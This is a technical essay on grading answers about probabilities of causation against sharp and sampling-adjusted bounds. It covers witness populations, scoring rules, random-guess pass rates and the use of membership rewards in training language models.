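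Monotonicity keeps a linear problem linear because it only sets some shares to zero. A cap on the share harmed also keeps it linear. If an assumption contradicts the data, the program has no solution, and checking for this generalises the test of monotonicity. In one of Bellot's examples, all four combinations of job training and employment occur in the data, so the program has no solution if the population is limited to three kinds of people. Each kind is defined by whether a person takes the training and how she would respond to it, so it can account for only one combination.

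### Bounds that are too wide or too narrow

When the sharp bounds are too hard to compute, a grader has to approximate them. If the approximate range is too wide, like Molinari's outer regions, some impossible answers pass. Making the range too narrow is worse for a test meant to fail only provably wrong answers, because some possible answers then fail.

Ranges become too wide when a method ignores part of what is known. In the inflammation example, the recovery rate if everyone took the drug is between 0.47 and 0.57. Dropping the independence assumption makes the problem easier to state as a linear program, but widens the range to 0.27–0.77. An answer of 0.70 would then pass, although it contradicts the diagram.

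Ranges become too narrow when a search misses some of the populations that fit. Xie and Li warn that their method may run into local optima once it includes intermediate variables such as inflammation. If a search for the smallest value stops at a local optimum, it gives a lower limit that is too high. Drawing populations at random can also make the range too narrow, because the most extreme ones are easy to miss.

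Rounding can also make a grader fail a possible answer. For the drug that seemed to work because more men took it, Mueller and colleagues give the upper limit on PNS as 0.01. The exact figure is 0.0146, so a grader who used 0.01 would wrongly fail an answer of 0.012. Graders should always round lower limits down and upper limits up.

For a problem that does not reduce to one linear program, Bellot combines two calculations that err in opposite directions. The first searches for actual populations that fit the constraints, so every value it finds is certainly possible. The second relaxes the constraints, so every value outside its range is certainly impossible. Running both until they nearly agree places the lower limit between 0.0213 and 0.0218 and the upper limit between 0.5818 and 0.5823. A grader can pass anything from 0.0218 to 0.5818 and fail anything below 0.0213 or above 0.5823. She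 should leave answers in the two small gaps undecided.

Bellot's software, partialid, also reports whether it has certified an interval as sharp. An uncertified interval may still be sharp, or it may be too wide.

A neural network can estimate the range without the optimization. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) trained one on artificial data sets, each made from a random causal model for which they knew the true answer. Given a new data set, the network outputs a probability distribution over possible answers. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the distribution should cover the whole identified interval and nothing outside it.

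In a test with an instrument, a treatment and an outcome, and 400 records per data set, the network took about 18 milliseconds, compared with about a second for a method that samples models at random. Its ranges had an average width of 0.47, compared with 0.60 for the sampling method, but narrower ranges aren't necessarily better for grading. The test used the middle 95% of the network's distribution, which stays spread over the whole identified interval even with unlimited data, so the range leaves out some possible answers at each end. Bellot and Dhir report 98.5% coverage for the network's ranges, but their tables don't specify whether a range had to contain the entire identified interval or only the true answer. A range that contains the true answer can still exclude other answers that the data allow.

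The guarantees also hold only as the amount of data grows without limit, and these tests involve at most three yes-or-no variables, for which exact formulas already exist. For now, a network like this is better for flagging suspicious answers than for failing them. A grader needs a *witness model* to confirm that a flagged answer is possible. This is an explicit distribution over response types and treatment choices that reproduces the data and yields that answer. Proving that the answer is impossible requires a bound that is certain not to be too narrow.

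### Choosing assumptions and reporting results

A grader should adopt an assumption only if the question states it, or if evidence from outside the data supports it so well that anyone competent to answer would accept it. Narrowing the range is not a reason to adopt it. She should also check that the assumption is consistent with the data, and use only data that the system received. A system that was not given the trial results by severity has made no error if it puts PNS at 0.35.

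Assumptions that are plausible but open to dispute can still be useful if she reports the results with and without them. Following Molinari's advice to add assumptions one at a time, the table starts with both studies of the invented drug, and each row keeps everything in the rows above it:

| What the grader adds | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.222 to 0.333 | 0.286 to 0.714 |
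| Trial results by severity | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.222 to 0.333 | 0.286 to 0.571 |
| At most 5% harmed | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.222 to 0.333 | 0.286 to 0.429 |
| Nobody harmed | 0.20 | 0.222 | 0.286 |

An answer of 0.45 for PNS fails in every row. An answer of 0.28 passes in the first two rows and fails in the third, so the grader should report that it implies the drug harms more than 5% of people. An answer that fails in either of the first two rows is wrong, as long as the system had the data. If it fails only in a later row, it contradicts that row's assumption, which may itself be false.

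## Checking the data before trusting the bounds

An answer of 0.45 for the share of people the invented drug helps (PNS) is provably wrong only if the figures from both studies are exact and describe the same population. Real studies seldom meet either condition. Before failing an answer, a grader should check that a single population could have produced both sets of figures, then estimate how much chance may have shifted the bounds.

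### Can both studies be right?

Everyone who chose the drug and recovered would also recover if the whole population took it. The trial's recovery rate with the drug therefore can't be lower than their share of the population. It also can't be higher than 1 minus the share who chose the drug and stayed ill. The same reasoning applies to the untreated rate, which gives two conditions that Tian and Pearl state:

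P(x,y) ≤ P(y_x) ≤ 1 − P(x,y')

P(x',y) ≤ P(y_x') ≤ 1 − P(x',y')

The data for the invented drug pass the check, since 0.45 ≤ 0.70 ≤ 0.95 and 0.15 ≤ 0.50 ≤ 0.65. In each inequality, the middle number is the trial's result, and the outer numbers are the worst-case range from the observational study alone. If both results fall inside their ranges, at least one population is consistent with both studies.

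If only 400 of the 1,000 treated people in the trial had recovered, the recovery rate would be 0.40, which implies 800 recoveries in a population of 2,000 if everyone took the drug. But 900 people in the observational study took it and recovered, so the 1,000 who declined it would have to account for minus 100 recoveries, which is impossible. No population fits both studies, so no answer about PN, PS or PNS could be right.

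The formulas for the bounds do not reliably reveal the problem:

| | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| PN | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| PS | 0 | −0.143 |
| PNS | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only PS looks wrong. The PN interval is the same as before, because its formula does not use the treated rate, and PNS seems to have an exact value. A grader who looked only at PNS would think she had unusually informative data. She should check the two conditions separately, or use a linear program, which would have no solution.

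### Why the studies may disagree

Chance is one possible cause. If the treated rate and the share of people who chose the drug and recovered were truly equal, a gap of 5 points or more in this direction would appear in fewer than 1 in 200 studies of this size. With only 100 treated patients in the trial, it would appear in about 1 in 6.

The studies may also have drawn on different populations. Trials often exclude the oldest and sickest patients, who still take the drug outside the trial. The treatment may differ too, since nurses in a trial may supervise every dose, while people at home skip some. Taking part in a trial may also change people's outcomes. *Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design* (2026), which combines experimental and observational data, has to assume that the experimental protocol does not itself affect the outcome.

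Passing the check is weak evidence that none of this has happened. Any treated rate from 0.45 to 0.95 would pass, as would any untreated rate from 0.15 to 0.65. Suppose half the trial patients had a mild form of the disease, but 60% of the people in the observational study did. With the recovery rates given earlier (85% of mild and 15% of severe patients recover untreated), the untreated rate in the observational population would be 0.57, not 0.50. Both rates pass, but the correct interval for PN would be 0.067 to 0.178, while the grader would be using 0.222 to 0.333. These intervals don't overlap, so she would pass only impossible answers.

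The error is so large because the formula for PN divides by P(x,y), which is 0.45, so each point of error in the untreated rate moves both limits by about 2.2 points. If severity is the only relevant difference between the populations, the grader can correct the error by reweighting the trial's results to match the observational study.

Tian and Pearl suggest a stricter check for treatments that plainly never prevent the outcome, a condition called monotonicity. If the data then fail the test of monotonicity, the two studies must describe different populations. But the same failure could also be evidence that the treatment harms people, and Mueller and Pearl infer this about the men in their main example. A sceptic could reply that the trial recruited sicker men, and the survival rates alone could not show which explanation is right.

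*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of tests for confounding. A falsification test assumes that confounding is below some level and looks for evidence against that assumption. It may find none simply because there is too little data. An equivalence test assumes that confounding is above that level and requires the data to show otherwise, much as regulators require evidence that a generic drug matches the original. A grader who wants to show that two populations match needs an equivalence test.

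The trial's designers could compare the two studies directly by asking each participant, before assigning treatment, which treatment she would choose. If the studies match, about 90% of those who would choose the drug and are assigned to it should recover, the same rate as among those who chose it in the observational study.

### Bounds for populations that do not match

When a grader knows that the populations differ, she can sometimes calculate wider bounds that allow for the difference. Xie and Li (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds from Incomplete and Subpopulation Data*, consider a vaccine studied only in adults, who make up 63.6% of a population. The usual formulas put PNS among adults between 0.481 and 0.523. Nothing is known about the young people, so PNS among them could be anything from 0 to 1. For the whole population, the lower limit is therefore 0.636 × 0.481 = 0.306,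 and the upper limit is 0.636 × 0.523 + 0.364 = 0.697.

Xie and Li prove that, without further assumptions, the adult data place no limit on PNS among the young. In 10,000 simulated populations, the PNS interval for the whole population averaged 0.585 wide when the second group had no data. Adding observational data for that group reduced the average width to 0.334, and adding trial data instead reduced it to 0.205.

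Assumptions about what the populations share can narrow the range. *Tightening Bounds on Probabilities of Causation By Merging Datasets* (2023) derives formulas for a target data set combined with an external one, assuming certain relationships hold in both.

Another approach is to find how much the populations would have to differ to change a conclusion. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for average effects. It limits how much the distribution of outcomes can differ between the trial and the target population, and reports the smallest difference at which the effect could be zero. For the invented drug, suppose the shares who recover and who stay ill can each be higher or lower than in the trial by up to some factor. The average effect could be zero once that factor reaches 1.29, because 61% might then recover with or without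 the drug.

A grader can use the same approach to check how secure a failing mark is. An answer of 0.40 for PN is impossible if 50% of the population would recover untreated, but possible if the true figure is 47% or lower. If the trial could plausibly be off by 3 points, she should not fail that answer.

### How noisy the limits are

Even when the populations match, the limits are only estimates. The delta method shows how uncertain they are by treating a formula as a straight line near the estimated values and working out how errors in its inputs carry through. The lower limit on PN can be written as

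1 + [P(x',y) − P(y_x')] / P(x,y)

The untreated trial rate, P(y_x'), has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = 0.0158. Dividing by 0.45 converts this to 0.035 on the PN scale. The observational rates contribute a standard error of 0.021, which accounts for each person falling in only one cell. The two errors are independent, so the lower limit has a standard error of √(0.035² + 0.021²) = 0.041. The same steps give 0.040 for the upper limit.

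The interval for PN is only 0.111 wide, so these errors matter. If researchers repeated both studies at the same size for the earlier population of 2,000 in which PN is 30%, the estimated interval would exclude the correct answer almost a quarter of the time. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the 1,000 untreated trial patients, so recruiting more of them would help most.

### Why estimated bounds tend to be too narrow

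Formulas that take the largest or smallest of several estimates add a bias. Suppose two candidates for a lower limit both have a true value of 0.20, and their estimates have independent standard errors of 0.02. The formula picks the larger estimate, which is above 0.20 three times out of four and averages 0.211. An upper limit uses the smallest candidate, so it tends to be too low. Both errors shrink the interval and can make a grader reject answers that are possible.

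The bias is small for the invented drug, because in each formula the chosen candidate is far from the others. It grows when many candidates are close together. If a grader used 20 clinics as an instrument and all 20 had the same true lower limit, the largest estimate would average almost 1.9 standard errors above it. The bias cannot be removed completely in general, but Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, adjust each candidate for its own imprecision before taking the maximum or minimum. In large samples, their corrected upper limit is at or above the true upper limit at least half the time, and their corrected lower limit is at or below the true lower limit at least half the time.

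Splitting patients into small groups can cause the same trouble. For example, a trial might test a useless drug with 1,000 people in each arm, half of whom recover whatever they take. An analyst then splits them into 20 groups, each with 50 treated and 50 untreated people. The true recovery rates allow a PNS from 0 to 0.50 in every group. But chance will make the drug look helpful in about half the groups, which raises their lower limits above zero, and the formula sets the lower limit to zero in the others. Averaged over the groups, the estimated interval will run from about 0.04 to 0.46, so the useless drug will seem to help at least 4% of people.

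*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) presents a method that uses patients' characteristics to narrow the bounds on PN. The method requires that few patients belong to groups where the candidates nearly tie. Severe violations of this requirement can make its intervals unreliable. When this is a concern, Zhang and colleagues suggest using coarser groups, though the bounds may then be wider.

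The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, also fails when candidates tie. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a method that simulates small errors in the rates and measures how the limits change.

### The whole range or the true value

A 95% confidence interval for a partially identified quantity can be designed to contain either the entire identified interval or only the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Imbens and Manski (2004) introduced the second kind in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* and showed that it can be narrower.

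To cover the whole range, a grader can extend each limit outward by 1.96 standard errors, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. But if the range is wide, the true value can't be near both ends, and an error at the farther end will almost never exclude it. To cover only the true value, the grader can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end and extend the limits by 1.645 standard errors.

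This shortcut breaks down when the interval is narrow compared with its standard errors, because the true value is then close to both ends. Imbens and Manski replace 1.645 with a number C that solves

Φ(C + width / larger standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. C rises from 1.645 for a wide interval to 1.96 for one of zero width. Without this correction, a quantity with a very narrow range could have a shorter confidence interval than one that the data identify exactly.

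For the invented drug, all three intervals are wide enough for C to be 1.645. The table rounds lower limits down and upper limits up:

| | Estimated limits | Standard errors | 95% for true value | 95% for whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PN | 0.222 to 0.333 | 0.041 and 0.040 | 0.155 to 0.400 | 0.142 to 0.412 |
| PS | 0.286 to 0.714 | 0.048 and 0.048 | 0.207 to 0.793 | 0.192 to 0.808 |
| PNS | 0.200 to 0.400 | 0.021 and 0.023 | 0.164 to 0.439 | 0.157 to 0.446 |

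The confidence interval for the true value is enough when a grader marks one answer, because the grader has at most about a 5% chance of wrongly failing any particular number inside the identified interval. If one system answers with the lowest possible value and another with the highest, the chance that the grader wrongly fails at least one of them can approach 10%. The confidence interval for the whole range of possible values keeps that chance to 5%.

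Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of interval in simulations. With 500 people, the interval for the true value had an average width of about 0.39, compared with 0.41 for the whole range, and both contained the true PN at least 95% of the time. Methods that assumed monotonicity, which was false in these simulations, gave much narrower intervals that almost never contained the true PN. Increasing the sample to 2,000 narrowed those intervals further without making them more accurate.

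They also analysed a real trial in which patients gargled with licorice or sugar water before doctors placed a breathing tube. PN is the share of patients with a sore throat after sugar water who would have avoided it with licorice. Half an hour after patients reached the recovery unit, the estimated lower limit was 50.1%, but its 95% interval started at 29.5%. A grader who ignored sampling error would have failed an answer of 45%, although the data from these 233 patients did not rule it out. An hour later, the estimated lower limit was 73.2% and its interval started at 57.8%, so an answer of 45% would fail even after allowing for sampling error.

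Confidence intervals can mislead when the estimated limits cross or nearly cross. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, warns that an interval may then be empty or, worse, very short, which suggests precision when the assumptions are actually wrong. The exact PNS of 0.10 from the incompatible data is an example.

For limits with independent errors, Stoye proposes calculating two intervals and reporting every value in either of them. One extends the estimated limits by 1.64 standard errors. The other extends a weighted average of the two limits by 1.96 of the average's own standard errors in each direction. This helps if the limits crossed by chance. If no population fits the data, there is no true value to cover, and Stoye concedes that it may be unclear what such an interval means.

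### How many records are enough

Li, Mao and Pearl calculated in 2022 how many records would estimate the PNS limits to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. They added up the largest possible margins of error for the separate rates. With m trial records and n observational records, the total is at most

1.96 × (√(1/m) + √(1/n))

This requires 6,147 records of each kind. Cheng and colleagues reduced the number to 1,921 by adding variances instead of margins, since independent errors often partly cancel. Their formula is

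1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n))

The invented drug has 2,000 records of each kind, which gives a margin of at most 0.049.

Average error is poor guidance for a grader, who needs to know how often an estimate is far off. Both papers use it to suggest that fewer records may be enough in practice, because it fell below 0.05 in their simulations with about 300 of each kind. In Li, Mao and Pearl's simulations with 1,537 records of each kind, some estimated lower limits were still higher than the true PNS, so a grader using them would have marked the correct answer wrong. Cheng and colleagues also define the average error in a way that lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

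These totals apply only to PNS. Estimating both PN limits for the invented drug to within 0.05 would take about 5,100 records of each kind. The number needed for PN varies because the formula magnifies errors more when fewer people both take a treatment and have the outcome.

### The lawsuit again

Tian and Pearl's imaginary lawsuit shows how extreme this can get. Their data prove that the drug killed Mr. A, with 100% assurance "barring sample errors". That proviso is important, because only one person in a thousand chose the drug and died, so the formula for PN multiplies any error in the trial's death rate by 1,000. The table changes only the number of deaths among the 1,000 untreated trial patients:

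| Deaths | Lower limit on PN | Upper limit on PN | What the data show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 1 | No population fits both studies |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | The drug killed Mr. A |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | Nothing about Mr. A |

With 13 deaths, the trial's untreated death rate is 1.3%, but 1.4% of the people in the observational study declined the drug and died. The formula then gives the impossible result that PN is at least 200%.

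If the true untreated death rate is exactly 1.4%, researchers who repeated the trial and kept the observational figures would get exactly 14 deaths only about 11% of the time. About 46% of trials would have fewer deaths and contradict the observational study, and 43% would have more and show nothing about Mr. A. The lower limit on PN has a standard error of about 4.6, although PN can only be between 0 and 1. Estimating this limit to within 0.05 would take about 32 million people in each of the four groups.

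Tian and Pearl's choice of numbers only partly explains this fragility. The lower limit on PN reaches 1 only when P(y_x') equals P(x',y), which is the lowest untreated rate compatible with the observational study. Data that prove a treatment caused the outcome in every treated person who had it would therefore become contradictory if the untreated rate were any lower. In Mueller and Pearl's figures for men, both trial rates are at their lowest compatible values, so one fewer survivor in either arm would leave no population that fits the data.

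### When to fail an answer

A grader should first check whether the data satisfy the compatibility conditions, allowing for sampling error. If the data violate them by more than chance can explain, she should withdraw the question. Otherwise, she should widen the bounds to allow for sampling error and fail only answers outside the widened range. For PN in the invented example, she would fail answers below 0.155 or above 0.400. If the true PN is 0.3, she would fail the correct answer in fewer than 1% of repeated studies, compared with almost 25% if she didn't widen the bounds.

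However, this rule lets more wrong answers pass. If the true upper limit is 0.333, an answer of 0.38 is impossible, but the rule would catch it only about three times in ten. It would catch 0.45 nine times in ten. Larger studies would raise these rates, while requiring more than 95% confidence would lower them.

The claim that the drug probably caused a chooser's recovery would still fail, because it requires a PN above 0.5. In Mr. A's case, the standard errors are larger than the whole range from 0 to 1, so no answer in that range would fail.

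An examiner who invents the data can avoid this problem by stating in the question that both studies describe the same population and that their rates are exact. She can then fail an answer of 0.38 outright.

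## Scoring an answer against the bounds

Suppose the question states that both studies describe the same population and that their rates are exact. Then PN, the share of choosers' recoveries that the drug caused, is between 2/9 and 3/9 (0.222 and 0.333). The grader still has to decide what form an answer should take and how many marks each answer should earn.

### Four forms of answer

The simplest rule, a *membership reward*, gives full credit to any single number inside the interval and none to a number outside it. The table compares this rule with three alternatives, using PN as the example.

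| The system gives | The grader checks | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Whether it lies in the interval | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Two endpoints | Whether both match the sharp bounds | 0.222 and 0.333 | 0.25 and 0.30 |
| An abstention | Whether the bounds are vacuous | "Can't tell", given only the observational study | "Can't tell", given both studies |
| One number and a witness model | Whether the model reproduces the data and yields the number | 0.30 with a population that fits | 0.30 with a population that does not |

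A program can grade a single-number answer instantly, as long as it allows for rounding in both the answer and the bounds. For example, 0.22 is just below the lower bound of 2/9, but a system might have correctly rounded a value within the bounds to get it, so the grader should pass it.

The rates from the studies don't determine a single value for PN, but they do determine its lower and upper bounds, so the grader can mark those bounds as exactly as she would mark a sum. She can also distinguish a weak answer from a false one. The answer "between 0.10 and 0.50" is true but needlessly wide, while "between 0.25 and 0.30" is false as a statement of what the data allow, because some populations that fit the data have a PN of 0.32.

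Asking for endpoints reveals that the question has no single answer. A system asked "What limits do the data place on the share who would not have recovered?" could pass by applying Tian and Pearl's formula and still give a confident single number to a patient who asks "What share would not have recovered?" To test for this, an examiner can ask for "a number or a range, whichever the data support" and include some questions with exact answers, such as the average effect.

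When only the observational study is available, "can't tell" is the complete answer. With both studies, that answer omits that PN is below one half, which is enough to decide a civil case.

Some examiners penalise wrong answers to make abstaining worthwhile. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme by Adam Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts T/(1 − T) points for a wrong answer. With T at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the system is more than 75% sure. Combined with a membership reward, however, this scheme doesn't encourage the right abstentions. A system that can do the arithmetic can give 0.30 and pass, so it gains nothing by abstaining. It would abstain only when unsure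 of its arithmetic, whether or not the question has a single answer.

### A witness for 0.30

This population is a witness for a PN of 0.30, because it fits all the data:

| | Always recovers | Helped | Harmed | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose treatment | p111 = 0.315 | p101 = 0.135 | p011 = 0.035 | p001 = 0.015 |
| Declined treatment | p110 = 0.10 | p100 = 0.15 | p010 = 0.05 | p000 = 0.20 |

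No share is negative. The grader then checks the rest by addition and one division:

| Check | Calculation | Result | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose drug, recovered | 0.315 + 0.135 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chose drug, stayed ill | 0.035 + 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Declined, recovered | 0.10 + 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Declined, stayed ill | 0.15 + 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Whole population | 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
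| Would recover with drug | 0.315 + 0.10 + 0.135 + 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Would recover without drug | 0.315 + 0.10 + 0.035 + 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PN | 0.135 / 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An answer of 0.34 has no witness. Helped choosers would have to make up 0.34 × 0.45 = 0.153 of the population. The two studies together imply that helped choosers exceed harmed choosers by 0.10 of the population, so harmed choosers would make up 0.053. But only 0.05 of the population chose the drug and stayed ill, so the choosers who never recover would have to make up −0.003, which is impossible.

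A grader who has a witness doesn't need to know the bounds. This is most useful in larger problems, where the exact bounds may be too hard to compute but checking one population is still easy. Requiring a witness also makes guessing much harder, because a system that guesses 0.30 must still find eight shares that satisfy every equation. If the witness is faulty, the grader can withhold the marks, but she can't conclude that the number is impossible, because another population might fit.

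A valid witness doesn't show that the answer is true, either. A PN of 0.30 determines all four shares among the choosers but doesn't fully determine those among the decliners. The earlier population of 2,000 had the same choosers but different decliners, and its PS was 60%, compared with 43% here.

Asking for two witnesses with different values of PN is a stricter test. Two such witnesses prove that the data don't determine PN, which a single number can't do. If the examiner asks for witnesses whose PN values are as far apart as possible, a perfect reply gives one with PN = 2/9 and one with PN = 3/9. This pair proves that the interval is at least that wide, and the formula for the bounds proves that it is no wider.

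### Which answers the data can rank

A membership reward gives 0.23 and 0.33 the same passing mark, and 0.34 and 0.99 the same failing mark. We can use the Brier score, a common measure for probabilities, to check whether the data justify any finer distinctions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

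Pick someone at random who chose the drug and recovered. The event is that she would have stayed ill without it. If the true PN is t, an answer of a has an expected Brier score of

t(1 − a)² + (1 − t)a² = a² − 2at + t

For an answer of b, the expected score is b² − 2bt + t. Subtracting the second from the first gives

a² − b² − 2t(a − b) = (a − b)(a + b − 2t)

Nobody can calculate the actual scores, because the event is unobservable. But to rank answers a and b, we only need to know whether t is above or below their midpoint, since the answer on the same side as t has the better score. We can therefore rank them from the data if the midpoint is outside the interval, but not if it is strictly inside.

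An answer of 0.40 has a worse expected score than the nearest endpoint, 0.333, whatever the true value of PN is, because the point halfway between them, 0.367, is higher than PN can be. The same reasoning applies to every answer outside the interval. The data are also enough to rank two impossible answers on the same side of the interval, so 0.34 is better than 0.40, and 0.40 is better than 0.99.

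If two answers are strictly inside the interval, the point halfway between them is too. PN could be on either side of that point, so we can't tell from the data which answer is closer to it. For example, 0.23 is closer than 0.33 only if PN is below 0.28.

The data also don't determine whether 0.34, which fails, is closer to PN than 0.23, which passes, because PN could be on either side of their midpoint, 0.285. If PN is 0.30, as in the witness, 0.34 is off by 0.04 and 0.23 is off by 0.07. Their expected Brier scores are 0.2116 and 0.2149, so the failing answer is slightly better. Answering 0.34 is still a provable mistake, because lowering the answer to 0.333 would improve its expected score in every population that fits the data. But a failing answer isn't necessarily further from the truth than a passing one, so a grader shouldn't report a pass rate as a measure of accuracy.

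### Scores that need an outcome

Forecasters already have ways to score ranges. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasts by language models, uses a version of the Winkler interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 95% range, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. If the score didn't include width, a forecaster could always get the best score by giving a range from minus infinity to infinity.

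This works for forecasts because the true figure eventually becomes known, but PN never does. The sharp range from 0.222 to 0.333 would score 0.111 wherever PN lies inside it. A range from 0.27 to 0.29 would score 0.02 if it contained the true PN, and about 1.9 if the true PN were 0.222. The data are consistent with both cases, so they can't determine which range scores better.

An examiner who invents a whole population knows its PN, so she could calculate such scores. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a similar training method, which rewards a model for short confidence intervals that contain the value of a known function. For PN, though, the system sees only data that many populations would produce, so its score would depend on which of them the examiner chose. Over many questions, the system would score best by learning what kinds of populations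 she tends to invent.

Scoring ranges is difficult even when the outcome is observed. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) consider a forecaster whose honest belief is a range, such as a 60% to 80% chance of rain. A scoring rule is *proper* if no other report would give her a better expected score than her honest one, whichever probability in her range is correct. They prove that a proper rule for such forecasts must be constant, which means it gives every report the same score and cannot reward honesty.

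A forecaster who knows nothing shows why. Her honest report is "0% to 100%". That range includes both certain rain and certain sunshine, so a proper rule must score it at least as well as any other report, whether or not it rains. Any other forecaster could then report "0% to 100%" without lowering their score, so the rule is proper for them only if their own honest report scores exactly the same as that one.

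Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. She pays the forecaster a share of what she gains from her decision. To decide, she has to weigh the low end of the range against the high end. If she announces equal weights in advance, a forecaster who believes 60% to 80% can report 70% and earn just as much. So she draws the weights at random after receiving the report, and tells the forecaster only how she will draw them. To do well under every weighting, the forecaster has to report both ends honestly. Singh and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then strictly the best strategy, provided that every weighting is possible and that each probability has a single best decision.

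The randomised payment still depends on whether it rains, so it can't be used for PN. A grader who has already computed the interval doesn't need it anyway. The theorem concerns a belief that only the forecaster knows, but the endpoints for PN follow from data the grader also has, so she can mark them directly.

### The midpoint, a prior or the full range

A system may have to give one number even when the data support only a range. The midpoint of the interval for PN, 0.278, is no more likely to be right than any other value in the interval, but it can be off by at most 0.056, while an answer at either endpoint could be off by as much as 0.111.

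Whether the midpoint is the most cautious choice depends on what the system is trying to avoid. Singh and colleagues discuss two rules for choosing with a range of probabilities. One is to average over the range, which gives the midpoint, 0.278, if every value has equal weight. The other is based only on the worst case and gives 0.333. That answer has the lowest worst-case expected Brier score because outcomes are harder to predict when their probability is closer to 50%. Both rules are reasonable, and the data can't show which answer is more accurate.

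Midpoints can also contradict each other. With the trial results by severity, the midpoints for PNS, PN and PS are 0.25, 0.278 and 0.429. But a PN of 0.278 and a PS of 0.429 imply a PNS of 0.45 × 0.278 + 0.35 × 0.429 = 0.275. A system that always gave the midpoint would pass all three questions even though its answers can't all be true of the same population.

Another option is to use a prior, a belief about the drug that comes from outside the data. Someone who thinks harm is rare might consider it most likely that the drug harms no choosers, with the probability falling steadily to zero at the largest amount of harm the data allow. Her average for PN would be 0.259. Someone who assumes that choosers' outcomes with and without the drug are independent would answer 0.30, because 30% of choosers would stay ill untreated. No amount of further data of the same kind would resolve their disagreement.

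A doctor who has to act may well find a prior based on long experience with similar drugs more useful than the midpoint. A grader can mark an answer that relies on a prior exactly only if the question states the prior. The question then tests whether the system can combine the prior with the data correctly.

An answer that gives the full range assumes nothing beyond the evidence, but it can be unhelpful if a decision depends on where in the range PN lies. It usually works well to ask for the range and, if someone needs a single number, to ask for that too, with the reason for choosing it. The grader can then mark the range exactly, check that the number lies inside it, and judge the reason separately.

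### How often a guess passes

A system that picks a number between 0 and 1 completely at random passes a membership test with a probability equal to the width of the interval:

| Quantity | Data | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| PN | Both studies | 11% |
| PNS | Both studies | 20% |
| PNS | Trial | 30% |
| PS | Both studies | 43% |
| PNS | Observational study | 80% |
| PN or PS | Observational study | 100% |

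A pass on PN from both studies is therefore much stronger evidence of skill than a pass on PS. A question with vacuous bounds should never count towards a pass rate, because any probability passes. Separate random guesses at PN, PS and PNS from both studies would all pass only about 1% of the time.

Real systems probably guess round numbers more often than values like 0.287. A system that always answered 0.50 would pass on PS and fail on PN and PNS. One that always answered 0.30 would pass on all three, even though those three answers are inconsistent with each other. The examiner should vary the data so that the intervals fall in different places, and report the system's pass rate alongside that of the best constant answer.

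Under Kalai and colleagues' penalty, a random guess earns w − (1 − w) × T/(1 − T) points on average, where w is the width of the interval. This is negative whenever T is larger than w. For PS, deducting one point for a wrong answer is enough to discourage guessing, since a guess then loses 0.14 points on average. For PNS from the observational study alone, the penalty would have to be more than 4 points.

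### Rewards for training

Developers improve language models by having them attempt many questions, scoring the attempts automatically and training the models to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. A membership reward could serve as the score because a computer can apply it. Two searches of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that trains a model on membership in an identified interval, so the evidence has to come from studies of similar rewards.

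The closest causal study is *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, by Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They rewarded models for matching the exact answer, to about two decimal places, on questions that included counterfactuals. The answers were exact because each question supplied a complete causal model. In these causal models, a separate, independent random draw decides a variable's value under each setting of its causes, so a person's potential outcomes are independent. For people who chose the invented drug, this assumption narrows the interval for PN to the single value 0.30. A system trained only on such questions might learn to make the assumption even when nobody has stated it.

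#### A flat reward

Many developers use a training method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. It makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if below. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all score the same.

With a membership reward, all the attempts in a group would often get the same reward. If each group has eight attempts and a model guesses PN at random, 39% of groups will contain no passes. Once 99% of its attempts pass, 92% of groups will contain only passes. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026), which trained models on counterfactual questions about rules, found that a sparse reward often left groups with no differences in reward. It also found that rewarding only the final answer biased the models towards labels indicating that something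 had changed.

The reward is the same everywhere inside the interval, but a model that makes arithmetic errors will pass more often if its answers centre on the midpoint. If its errors on PN have a standard deviation of 0.05, answers centred on the midpoint, 0.278, pass 73% of the time, and answers centred on 0.23 pass only 54% of the time. Training would therefore favour the midpoint, even though the data don't support it over any other value in the interval.

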